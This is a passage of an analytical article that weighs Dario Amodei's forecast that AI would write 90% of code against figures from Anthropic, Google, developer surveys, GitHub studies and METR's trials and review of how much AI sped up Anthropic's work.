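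"Across teams" could mean that individual teams ranged from 70% to 90%, in which case the company average had to be below 90% unless nearly all the code came from teams at the top of that range. It could also mean that Anthropic knew the company's total only to within 20 percentage points. Either way, 90% was the highest figure Anthropic was prepared to give for the whole company, and it had no motive to pick a low number because it was selling the tool.

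Some individual engineers did reach 100%. Cherny said at a conference in June 2026 that he hadn't written a line of code by hand in about eight months, and that Claude Code was by then "100% written by Claude Code" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also quotes an unnamed employee who, as of May 2026, had written no code for around five months. If their memories are right, both stopped writing code themselves after the forecast's deadline.

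Heavy users of AI have a disproportionate effect on the company average, because the average counts lines of code and they tend to produce a lot of them. Suppose Claude writes all the code for three of ten engineers and 60% of the code for the other seven. If everyone merges 1,000 lines, Claude's share is 72%. If the first three merge 3,000 lines each and the others still merge 1,000, it's 82.5%, even though seven of the ten engineers still write 40% of their code themselves. A company can therefore approach 90% while many of its staff work in a fairly traditional way.

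### September 2025 and February 2026

| Date | Source | Which code | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before late February 2025 | Anthropic | Merged, whole company | Low single digits |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | Merged, whole company | About 50% |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | Merged, a minority of teams | About 90% |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | All useful code, whole company | Closer to 90% than 50% |
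| January 2026 | Spokesperson, quoted by Nolan | Whole company, type of code not specified | 70–90% |
| January 2026 | Spokesperson, quoted by Nolan | Claude Code's own code | About 90% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Merged, whole company | More than 80% |

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published monthly figures for the share of its code written by AI, which would show when it reached each level. Its June 2026 report charts how much code each person contributed in every quarter since 2021, but gives the AI-written share only for the beginning and end of the relevant period. Greenblatt had suggested that Anthropic put the number in a system card, the document it releases with a new model to describe the model's abilities and risks, because he trusted precise statements there more than its leaders' remarks. Anthropic has used system cards to report on staff surveys. The one for Claude Opus 4.7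 explains the method of a March 2026 poll, but that poll measured how much more employees said they produced with AI, not how much of the code AI wrote.

Anthropic has since turned to other measures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. In October, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. These measures may be more informative than lines of code, but they can't show what the AI-written share was a year earlier. The problem extends beyond code. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown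 University, describes the evidence on how far AI has automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

Even so, the figures are good enough to judge September 2025. Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote 50% of merged code in October, and the share is unlikely to have been 90% a month earlier unless that estimate is far too low. If it has the same flaw as Anthropic's count, and conventional tools generated half of the lines that AI didn't write, dropping those lines would raise the share only to 67%. The forecast could have come true on time only if throwaway code counts. Nobody can rule that out, but Amodei's own range in September, "70, 80, 90%", suggests that he wasn't sure of it either.

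February 2026 is harder to judge. Linear interpolation between 50% in October and 80% in May gives about two-thirds in mid-February. The true figure was probably higher, because Cherny's experience suggests that a lot changed in November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which he credited along with Claude Code. A reasonable guess is that Claude was writing 65–80% of merged code when the interview came out. If half of the remaining lines were machine-generated, excluding them would raise this to 79–89%, still below 90%.

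With throwaway code included, the share could well have been over 90% by then. If AI wrote 75% of merged code and 98% of throwaway code, for example, staff would have had to run only about twice as much throwaway code as they merged for the total to exceed 90%. So Amodei's statement to Patel was defensible if he was counting all code, as Anthropic later said its leaders did. But he didn't say so in the interview, and most listeners would have assumed he meant the code in Anthropic's products.

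In October 2025, Greenblatt guessed that a reasonable version of the forecast would take nine to 15 months to come true at Anthropic rather than three to six, which meant between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's figure for May, near the end of that period, was more than 80% and possibly around 90% after corrections. For merged code, Amodei was probably wrong about the date by at least several months, but AI came close to writing 90% of it within about 14 months of his forecast.

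## Was AI writing 90% of the code elsewhere?

Across the software industry, AI was writing far less than 90% of the code in September 2025, and this was still true in March 2026. Programmers at hundreds of companies estimated its share at a little under a quarter in late 2025 and around 30% in early 2026. Google, which builds its own coding models, reported about half. Amodei's narrower claim, that the forecast had come true for "many people downstream using our models", is probably correct, because it only requires many heavy users.

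### What Google and Microsoft reported

Google has reported how much of its new code AI generates several times, so its progress is easier to follow than most companies'. AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code in October 2024, according to *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024). The share was around 30% in 2025, according to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026). It had reached 50% by that autumn and 75% by April 2026, as chief executive Sundar Pichai announced in *Cloud Next ‘26* (Google, 2026).

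So Google was probably at or a little below 50% when the six months ended. Journalists who graded the forecast that September had only older numbers. ITPro used Google's figure from 2024 and one that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had given in April 2025. The journalists were right that the forecast had failed, but Google was closer to 90% than its 2024 figure suggested.

Nadella's figure is hard to interpret. He said software had probably written perhaps 20–30% of the code "inside of our repos today" and in some of Microsoft's projects. Taken literally, that includes code from long before AI could program. If a company had 10 million old lines, AI would have to add about 4.3 million new ones to reach 30% of the total, which seems like a lot for the tools of early 2025. He more likely meant new code, or particular projects. According to TechRadar's *A shockingly high amount of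 Microsoft code is now written by AI*, he also said AI was better at writing new code than at changing old code. At the same event, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted that AI would write half of Meta's code within a year, a much slower forecast than Amodei's.

The figure closest in date to the Patel interview comes from Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet. On an earnings call in February 2026, she said that coding agents wrote about 50% of the company's code and that engineers then reviewed it, Computer Weekly reported. Pichai gave the same figure for the previous autumn. Either Google's share did not change all winter and then rose 25 points in about two months, or Ashkenazi was repeating an old figure. The second seems more likely, in which case the share in February was perhaps 60%.

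Google and Microsoft both sell AI coding tools, so they have a reason to report high numbers, but neither reported a figure close to 90% in this period.

### Startups and early adopters

AI was already writing 90% of the code at some small companies before Amodei made his forecast. In March 2025 Jared Friedman, a partner at the startup investor Y Combinator, said that AI had generated 95% of the codebase at a quarter of the companies in its latest batch. A company that is a few months old has no old code to work around and few customers to upset if something breaks, so it can give AI far more of its coding than a bank can.

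Early adopters also tend to meet one another, which can make their habits look universal. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, predicted at the start of 2026 that AI would write almost all code from then on. Its writer spoke to people in San Francisco soon afterwards and found only one who was not "giving in" to AI agents. This man programs embedded devices in low-level languages, and even he got between a third and a half of his code from agents.

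He met the man at a conference called the Pragmatic Summit, where Laura Tacho presented very different numbers. Tacho was chief technology officer of DX, which sells software for tracking developers' productivity. Her data covered 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies over the three months to 1 February. Almost all of them used an AI assistant at least once a month, but AI had written just over a quarter of their production code, as ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI* reported.

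### Surveys across many companies

DX asks developers how much of their merged code AI wrote, counting code that was merged without major rewrites. According to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026), the average share rose from 22% in the last quarter of 2025 to 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026. Among developers who used AI every day, it rose from 24.1% to 30.8%. DX had expected a bigger rise after the models released in November, and suggested that most teams had not yet changed how they worked.

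DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), published in July, raised these numbers to 24% and 34%. The first set came from a preview, so DX may have had more answers by July.

People are bad at estimating how much of their code AI writes, and DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) acknowledges errors in both directions. Developers may overstate their use of AI if they think their managers want to see it, or overlook code that agents produced without them. DX therefore treats the answers as estimates of how much coding work people hand to AI, not how many lines it writes.

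That matters because AI tends to write longer code. To write 90% of the lines while doing only 30% of the work, it would have to use 21 times as many lines as a person for the same work. DX's automatic records show the median pull request growing from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026. AI's share of lines may well have been higher than its share of the work, but a gap that large is not believable.

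The average also gives every developer equal weight, however much code they merge. If one developer merges 3,000 lines, 90% from AI, and another merges 1,000 lines, 10% from AI, their average is 50%, but AI wrote 70% of the code.

Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, got a higher number with a looser question. It asked 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers what share of their code in 2025 was "generated or significantly assisted" by AI, and the average answer was 42%, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). That could include code a programmer typed by hand after asking a chatbot how to fix a function. Even so, the average was less than half of the 90% Amodei had forecast.

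### What GitHub shows

Researchers can check some code for AI use because millions of programmers publish theirs on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of a program). They took functions that people had written in 2018, before AI could write them, and had a language model describe each one in English. A second model then wrote a new function from each description. The classifier learned to tell human from AI code using these pairs of functions, which did much the same job. Given one function of each kind that it hasn't seen before, it rates the AI one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

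The team ran it on open-source projects written in the programming language Python. By December 2024, AI was writing 30.1% of the functions from contributors in the United States, 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. The final version of the paper, which the journal Science put online in January 2026, lowered the American figure to 29%. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) says in its abstract that AI "currently" writes that much, and Complexity Science Hub titled its article *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. But the data stop around the start of 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Code. They show where the industry stood when Amodei made his forecast, and AI's share would have had to triple by September for the forecast to come true.

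Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for September 2025 or early 2026. The counts that exist for those dates cover only code that agents have labelled as their own. Claude Code, for example, normally adds itself as a co-author when it makes a commit (a saved batch of changes).

- *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found traces of agents in 15–19% of GitHub projects in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) later put the figure at 22–29%, from a study of 128,018 projects. A project counts even if an agent made only a handful of its commits, so these percentages are much higher than the agents' share of the code.
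- AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million repositories that other software depends on heavily. Agents were co-authors of 2% of pull requests there in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026.
- Eight days before the Patel interview came out, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026), in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, reported that Claude Code was the author of 4% of public commits on GitHub. They expected it to pass 20% by the end of the year.

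These counts miss much of the code written with AI. When a programmer accepts an autocomplete suggestion, the code is recorded under the programmer's name with no sign of AI. The editor Cursor labelled almost none of its work before February 2026, according to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), and some teams combine several commits into one before merging, which can delete the label. So 4% is a minimum for one product on one website, and it doesn't show that people wrote the other 96%.

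### Why the numbers are so far apart

Suppose a team makes ten commits in a week, totaling 1,000 lines. An agent makes two of the commits, labels them, and writes 200 lines in each. People make the other eight, which contain 600 lines, including 300 from autocomplete suggestions they accepted.

Different methods could give different but accurate measures of AI's share of the same week's work. Counting labelled commits would put it at 20%, and counting the lines in those commits would put it at 40%. Including autocomplete would raise it to 70% of the code. A researcher counting projects with any trace of an agent would include this one, and a classifier might estimate anything up to 70%, depending on how much the programmers edited what AI gave them.

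*Agentic Much?* also found that agents' commits are larger than human ones, so counting commits understates how many lines agents write. Company announcements can overstate it. Google describes its 75% as "AI-generated and approved by engineers", which could cover both a whole feature that an agent built and the end of a line that someone accepted by pressing a key. Companies with low figures also have little reason to announce them.

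| Period | Source | What they counted | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Daniotti and colleagues | Python functions by Americans on GitHub | 29–30% |
| April 2025 | Nadella, quoted by ITPro | Code in Microsoft's repositories and some projects | 20–30% |
| 2025 | Sonar, cited by EconoTimes | Code AI generated or significantly assisted | 42% |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | Google's new code | 50% |
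| October 2025 | AI World | Agent-labelled pull requests in critical open-source projects | 2% |
| October–December 2025 | DX | Merged code, by developers' estimates | 22–24% |
| January–March 2026 | DX | Merged code, by developers' estimates | 27–34% |
| February 2026 | Ashkenazi, quoted by Computer Weekly | Google's code written by agents | About 50% |
| February 2026 | O'Laughlin and colleagues | Public GitHub commits labelled by Claude Code | 4% |

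The surveys are the best guide to AI's share of the code that professional programmers produce, since they cover private code at many kinds of company. They probably overestimate the share for the whole industry, because companies that pay DX to measure their developers are likely to be keener on new tools than the average employer.

### "Many people downstream"

An average of 27.4% is consistent with many programmers getting 90% of their code from AI. But at most about 30% of DX's developers could have been doing so in early 2026, and only if all the others were getting none. The real proportion must have been much lower, since most of the others were using AI too.

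But "many people" can be a small proportion of developers. If 5% of the 121,000 developers in Tacho's data had reached 90%, that would be about 6,000 people in that sample alone. Some of them would have been using OpenAI's or Google's models rather than Anthropic's. Still, with Claude Code making 4% of all public commits and well-known programmers announcing that they had stopped writing code by hand, it would be surprising if Amodei was wrong about this.

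The claim would have been hard to get wrong. Y Combinator's figures suggest that it was already true of some startups when Amodei made the forecast in March 2025, and it was clear by then that some enthusiasts would soon be getting nearly all their code from AI.

### The twelve-month forecast

Amodei had said that by 10 March 2026 "we may be in a world" in which AI writes essentially all new code. The industry had not reached that point by then, though the forecast isn't strictly false because he said "may". DX's highest figure for AI's share of code that quarter is 34%. Google, which was far ahead of the average, told investors a month before the deadline that its share was about 50%. Even at Anthropic, AI was probably writing less than 90% of merged code.

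John Gruber of the technology blog Daring Fireball wrote on 13 March 2026 that AI might well be generating 90% of the lines of code written that day, and that the true figure was probably higher. He had put Amodei's forecast in his calendar a year earlier, expecting to laugh at it when the reminder came up.

His reason was that people were using AI both to write code they would otherwise have typed and to make apps and services that nobody would have written without it. He thought people might be writing about as much code as a year before, while AI wrote at least ten times that amount.

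A programmer might write 1,000 lines of code a month by hand at work while Claude writes another 250, making AI's share 20%. A year later, she still writes 1,000 lines a month by hand, but Claude now writes 9,000, most of them for a family budgeting app and a website for her running club. AI's share is now 90%, but her employer may not have noticed any difference.

If AI writes *r* lines for every line a person writes, its share of the code is *r* / (1 + *r*). Nine lines to one gives 90%, and Gruber's ten to one gives 91%. "Essentially all" is much harder to reach, because a share of 99% takes 99 lines to one.

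The argument is sound as arithmetic, and the extra code should count for something, as it does under Redwood Research's rule. But Gruber offered no measurements. Testing his claim would require counting the lines people and AI each wrote in March 2025 and March 2026, including in private projects and on services that build apps for people who can't program. It would also require deciding whether to count apps that were used once and abandoned.

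The available data suggest he overestimated AI's share of the code. If people wrote as much as before and AI wrote ten times as much as they did, the total amount of code should have grown several times over. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports that commits grew by 25% in the year to August 2025. If AI had made all of the additional commits and no others, it would have made 20% of the total. He could still be right, because those figures stop more than six months before he wrote, and agents put more lines in each commit.

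AI World's counts support one part of his argument. In critical open-source projects, human-authored pull requests rose from around 300,000 to 400,000 in a few months while the agents' share was growing, so people were not writing less. Human-authored pull requests then fell for two months from March, though AI World notes that activity dips every April. But by May there was still only about one agent pull request for every nine by people. Even if AI had written half the lines in the human-authored pull requests, the agents' pull requests would have to be 36 times as long as those on average for AI to reach 90% of the lines.

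Critical open-source projects are also unlikely to include code like a running club's website. Gruber could be right about all the code that anyone generated on 13 March 2026, most of which researchers will never see. But the more natural reading of what Amodei said is that he meant code produced by professional programmers, and AI's share of that code was almost certainly far below 90%.

### Late 2026

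AI's share rose quickly after the deadline, with DX's average reaching 52.7% in the second quarter of 2026. The average was about the same at small and large companies. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reported a similar result in October from the annual survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In that survey, 90% of developers used coding agents every week.

The labelled share of public code has grown even faster, though it varies with the sample. Amplifying (2026) found agent labels on 21% of 600 recent pull requests in August, and Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) gives 32.5% for late September. At the end of November the share was 17.8% of 1,990 pull requests, and nearly all the labelled ones were from Claude Code. That makes O'Laughlin and colleagues' forecast of 20% by the end of the year look reasonable, although their forecast was for commits,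 not pull requests.

In late October, EconoTimes still cited Pichai's April figure for Google, which was that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported that Meta was aiming for a similar level by the middle of the year. Pichai announced the 75% more than seven months after the deadline for Amodei's 90%.

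## How much faster did AI make software work?

Amodei estimated that AI was making Anthropic's work as a whole about 15–20% faster when the Patel interview came out. The best experiment outside Anthropic couldn't establish whether AI was saving programmers time, though the people who ran it thought it probably was. By October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace, probably mostly because of AI.

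### Why 90% of the code can mean a small speedup

Engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, such as reading old code, choosing a design and talking to colleagues. If AI speeds up only the writing, the rest takes as long as before. Amdahl's law gives how much faster the whole job gets. It comes from the computer architect Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about how much extra processors could speed up a program.

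S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here *p* is the share of time spent writing code before AI, *s* is how many times faster AI makes the writing, and *S* is the speedup of the whole job.

Suppose writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time, or 12 hours of a 40-hour week. If AI made the coding instant, the same work would take 28 hours, a speedup of 1.43 times. A better coding model could exceed that speedup only by also shortening the other 28 hours of work. To make the whole job 1.2 times faster, AI would have to make the coding 2.25 times faster, cutting it from 12 hours to 5 hours and 20 minutes.

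| Share of time spent writing code | Writing 2.25 times faster | Writing ten times faster | Writing instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.20 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.38 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 1.64 | 2.70 | 3.33 |

The middle column approximates the speedup if AI writes 90% of the lines instantly and the engineer types the rest at the old speed. For an engineer who spends 30% of the week writing code, going from 90% to 100% raises the speedup only from 1.37 to 1.43. The "big difference" that Amodei saw between 90% and 100% would therefore have to come from something else, such as running several agents at once.

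Someone also has to review the AI's code. If reviewing it adds four hours to the week, the speedup falls from 1.37 to 1.2. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that human code review had become a bottleneck as its staff produced more code, and gave this as an example of Amdahl's law.

In the formula, *p* is the share of time before AI, and it's easy to use the share after AI by mistake. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how much they speed up work, gives an example in an analysis of its own staff's coding sessions (METR, 2026). In its example, a researcher spends four hours a day coding with Claude Code, at four times the old speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI the coding would have taken 16 hours, so the researcher fits 20 hours of work into eight, a speedup of 2.5 times. If coding had taken half the day before AI, making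 it four times faster would give a speedup of only 1.6 times.

Amdahl's law doesn't account for the new work people take on when they use AI, much of which has little value. Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that engineers who get 90% of their code from AI are less than twice as productive, and certainly nowhere near ten times, because AI lets them easily generate "lots of very low value code".

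Suppose an engineer still writes 1,000 lines of code a week and Claude adds 9,000 lines of dashboards and small tools. The engineer now produces ten times as much code, but if the added lines are worth as much as 300 of the engineer's own, the total value rises by only 30%.

One reader of Greenblatt's post found this surprising, since Greenblatt was counting code that people had committed to the company's repositories. But people also commit code they could do without. METR asked one staff member to go through eight pieces of finished work, and the person wouldn't have done three and a half of them without AI. Those three and a half made up about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand.

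### Amodei's 15–20%

Patel asked why no AI company seemed to be pulling ahead, since the company with the best coding model should have had a lasting advantage if these models were so useful. Amodei said that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", and that six months earlier it had been maybe 5%, which was too little to matter. He expected the speedup to snowball, and cited Amdahl's law as the reason it would take work to remove whatever was still slowing the company down.

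Amodei didn't define "total factor speed up". The phrase resembles "total factor productivity", economists' term for how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. From the context, he probably meant how much faster Anthropic was developing models than it would have without AI. At 1.2 times the speed, Anthropic would do a year's work in ten months.

A few minutes earlier, Amodei had sounded much more impressed, calling the gains within Anthropic "really unambiguous" and saying the tools "make us a lot more productive". He said that under such commercial pressure the company had "zero time for feeling like we're productive when we're not".

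These statements can fit together, because a company's staff can speed up much more than the company does. Developing a model also takes computing power, and faster engineers don't make an experiment finish sooner. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, quotes a rule of thumb from Greenblatt that the overall speedup equals the researchers' speedup raised to the power of 0.55. By that rule, Anthropic would be 15–20% faster if its researchers were about 30–40% faster, which most people would call a lot more productive.

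Amodei was more confident than his evidence justified. He said Anthropic saw its productivity "every few months in the form of model launches", so it couldn't be fooling itself. But if a company releases a model every three months, a 20% speedup brings the next one forward by about two weeks. Anthropic was also adding staff and computing power, so nobody could tell from a launch date whether AI, the new staff or the extra computing power had saved those two weeks.

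According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he told Benioff in October 2025 that teams using Claude were roughly ten times more productive, which also conflicts with his 15–20% figure. By his later account, AI had been speeding up Anthropic by about 5% two months earlier. If AI made coding ten times faster but the company only 5% faster, coding must have been about 5% of the company's work, which is hard to believe. He may have been describing a few exceptional teams, or the magazine may have paraphrased him loosely.

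The February figure is the more believable of the two. Amodei gave it when asked directly about the size of the effect, and it is surprisingly low for someone whose company sells the tool.

### METR's experiments

Patel's main evidence against large gains was METR's 2025 trial. He said developers in the trial felt more productive with AI, but "how much was actually merged back in" fell by 20%.

METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on projects they already worked on. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%.

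METR measured how long tasks took, not how much code the developers merged. The two measures give similar results, since developers who take 19% longer on each task finish about 16% fewer tasks in the same time. Patel was right about the more important point, that developers can be badly wrong about whether AI is helping them.

The 19% slowdown is not a reliable estimate for Anthropic in 2026, because the trial ran from February to June 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor, and tested AI in a difficult setting. A table from the study, which the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog, lists likely reasons for the slowdown. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their projects, which were ten years old and had over a million lines of code. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated.

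Eleven days after the interview came out, METR published results from a second trial, which had begun in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), AI changed the time that tasks took as follows:

- For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more.
- For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

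These results mean that work went about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI. Both intervals include zero change, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The first figure is close to Amodei's 15–20%, but it describes single tasks by ten volunteers, while he was describing a whole company.

METR called the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

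Leaving out tasks that AI speeds up makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If the developer submits only the second five, the trial will show no speedup. METR therefore thought its estimates were probably too low, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though it couldn't tell how much more. Developers running several agents also found it hard to report how long a task took, because they worked on something else while they waited.

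METR tried two other methods in early 2026, and both gave higher numbers. In the first, an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven METR staff members in January and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. The person with the largest savings also ran the most agents at once, more than two on average. METR treats these numbers as a rough upper limit because they leave out everything people did without Claude Code and include work that was barely worth doing.

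The second was a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), which asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own employees, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains of any group.

None of these methods gives a precise figure for February 2026. The trials were more careful but missed the tasks where AI helped most, and the other two methods relied on guesses about how long work would have taken without AI. Programmers were probably getting a real benefit by then, but people who thought they were working three times as fast were probably overestimating the speedup.

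### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Kwa puts code per person at 2.5 times the old level in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Amodei spoke to Patel in February 2026, in the middle of this rise.

Anthropic says that eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The eightfold increase in lines is another sign that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code. If Claude wrote only 80%, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times as much as an engineer used to merge in total, but engineers who had largely handed coding over to Claude were surely not typing more than before.

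Kwa tried to work out what producing eight times as much code means for a researcher's real output. He assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. If each piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, as in Amdahl's law, researchers could at most double their code output. An eightfold rise therefore means they changed how they work. For instance, they might now try five versions of an experiment instead of thinking for longer and trying one.

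To allow for this, Kwa used a standard economic formula in which extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. With coding at half the time, it makes output grow with the square root of the amount of code, and the square root of eight is 2.83. He then considered reasons why the new code might be worth less than the old:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. At a middle value of 1.83, the real increase in code is 4.4 times.
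- AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Taking this into account as well brings a researcher's gain down to roughly two times.
- Researchers may write code that doesn't help their research, perhaps because doing it with AI is fun.

Kwa settled on an estimate of about 2.5 times, which by Greenblatt's rule would make Anthropic as a whole about 1.7 times faster. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

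His method also gives a rough check on Amodei's estimate of 15–20%. With 2.5 times as much code in late 2025, researchers would have been about 1.6 times as productive and the company 29% faster. If AI's code was 1.83 times as long as it needed to be, the company would have been only 9% faster. Amodei's estimate is between the two. The figures for early 2026 give 37–62%, so his estimate may have been a little low by the time he spoke. But the method depends on several guesses, and he could just as well have been right.

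Anthropic's staff reported bigger gains than Kwa's. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, which should have excluded the dashboards and small tools. It expected the true figure to be "somewhat lower". It said many people may not have thought carefully about the question, and it mentioned METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

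Four times looks too high for another reason. By Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold gain would have made Anthropic more than twice as fast overall. But in the model's April system card, which Kwa quotes, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the only detailed outside study of how much faster the company was working. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and looking at records of test scores, computing power and staff numbers.

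METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The main published evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the growth in computing power for training didn't explain this. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

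If Anthropic was moving 1.9 times as fast and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, then AI was adding about 72% to its pace. This fits well with the figures Amodei gave Patel in February 2026. He said the effect was then 15–20%, up from 5% in about August 2025, so it had tripled or quadrupled in six months. At the same rate of growth, it would have reached 45–80% by August 2026.

The agreement could be partly luck, because METR's estimate is very uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the test scores. When METR included other companies' models, it got 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. METR also thought that things other than AI had contributed more in late 2025,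 so the review is weak evidence of how much AI was helping in the month of the interview.

A more basic limitation is that the tests consist of well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on messier work might not have sped up as much. Readers also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping its competitors.

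Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic's leaders had tended to give the more impressive of two possible numbers for the share of code written by AI, but here the company published the less impressive one.

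If AI doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, which AI doesn't affect much in the short run. So to double the overall pace, researchers have to find better methods two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to get faster by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first and each new one takes more work.

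Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review. Her figure of ten times is close to the 12 times that some Anthropic staff were informally reporting, but under Greenblatt's rule, 3.5 times would be enough for the same result. The gap between 3.5 and ten shows how little anyone knows about how labour and computing power combine in AI research. It also makes it risky to judge a company's progress by how productive its engineers feel, or the other way round.

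### Where was the "renaissance of software"?

Amodei mostly blamed slow adoption for the missing "renaissance of software" that Patel asked about. His estimate of 15–20% gives a simpler explanation.

By February 2026, AI was writing most of Anthropic's merged code, but Amodei estimated that the company was only 15–20% faster. Programmers elsewhere were getting about a quarter of their code from AI, so they had probably gained less. If they had gained 5%, as Anthropic had six months earlier, an industry that used to release 1,000 new features a month would release 1,050, and Patel could hardly have noticed the extra 50.

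There was also little sign of a boom in GitHub commits, which grew by only 25% in the year to August 2025. Patel was right that the renaissance hadn't arrived. But its absence was only evidence against very large gains, which Amodei wasn't claiming for the industry or even for his company as a whole.

According to Anthropic's June report, programmers and their agents made about one billion commits on GitHub in 2025, or 19 million a week. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, more than 14 times as many. If people were still making as many commits as before, AI and other automated tools made about 93% of the total. That makes Gruber's claim look more plausible than GitHub's 2025 figures did, though it doesn't show that he was already right in March.

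Fourteen times as many commits doesn't mean 14 times as much useful software. An agent might save its work 50 times while building something that a person would have saved three times. Many of the new projects may also have only one user. Growth was far slower in the critical open-source projects that AI World tracks, where a maintainer has to approve new code.

Some of the extra work is also hard to see from outside. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error in the company's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Customers got a more reliable service, but no new product or feature that Patel could have pointed to. Counting this as four years of extra output would be misleading, because Anthropic had been putting the work off and would probably never have paid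 someone to spend four years on it.

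## How close was AI to doing a software engineer's whole job?

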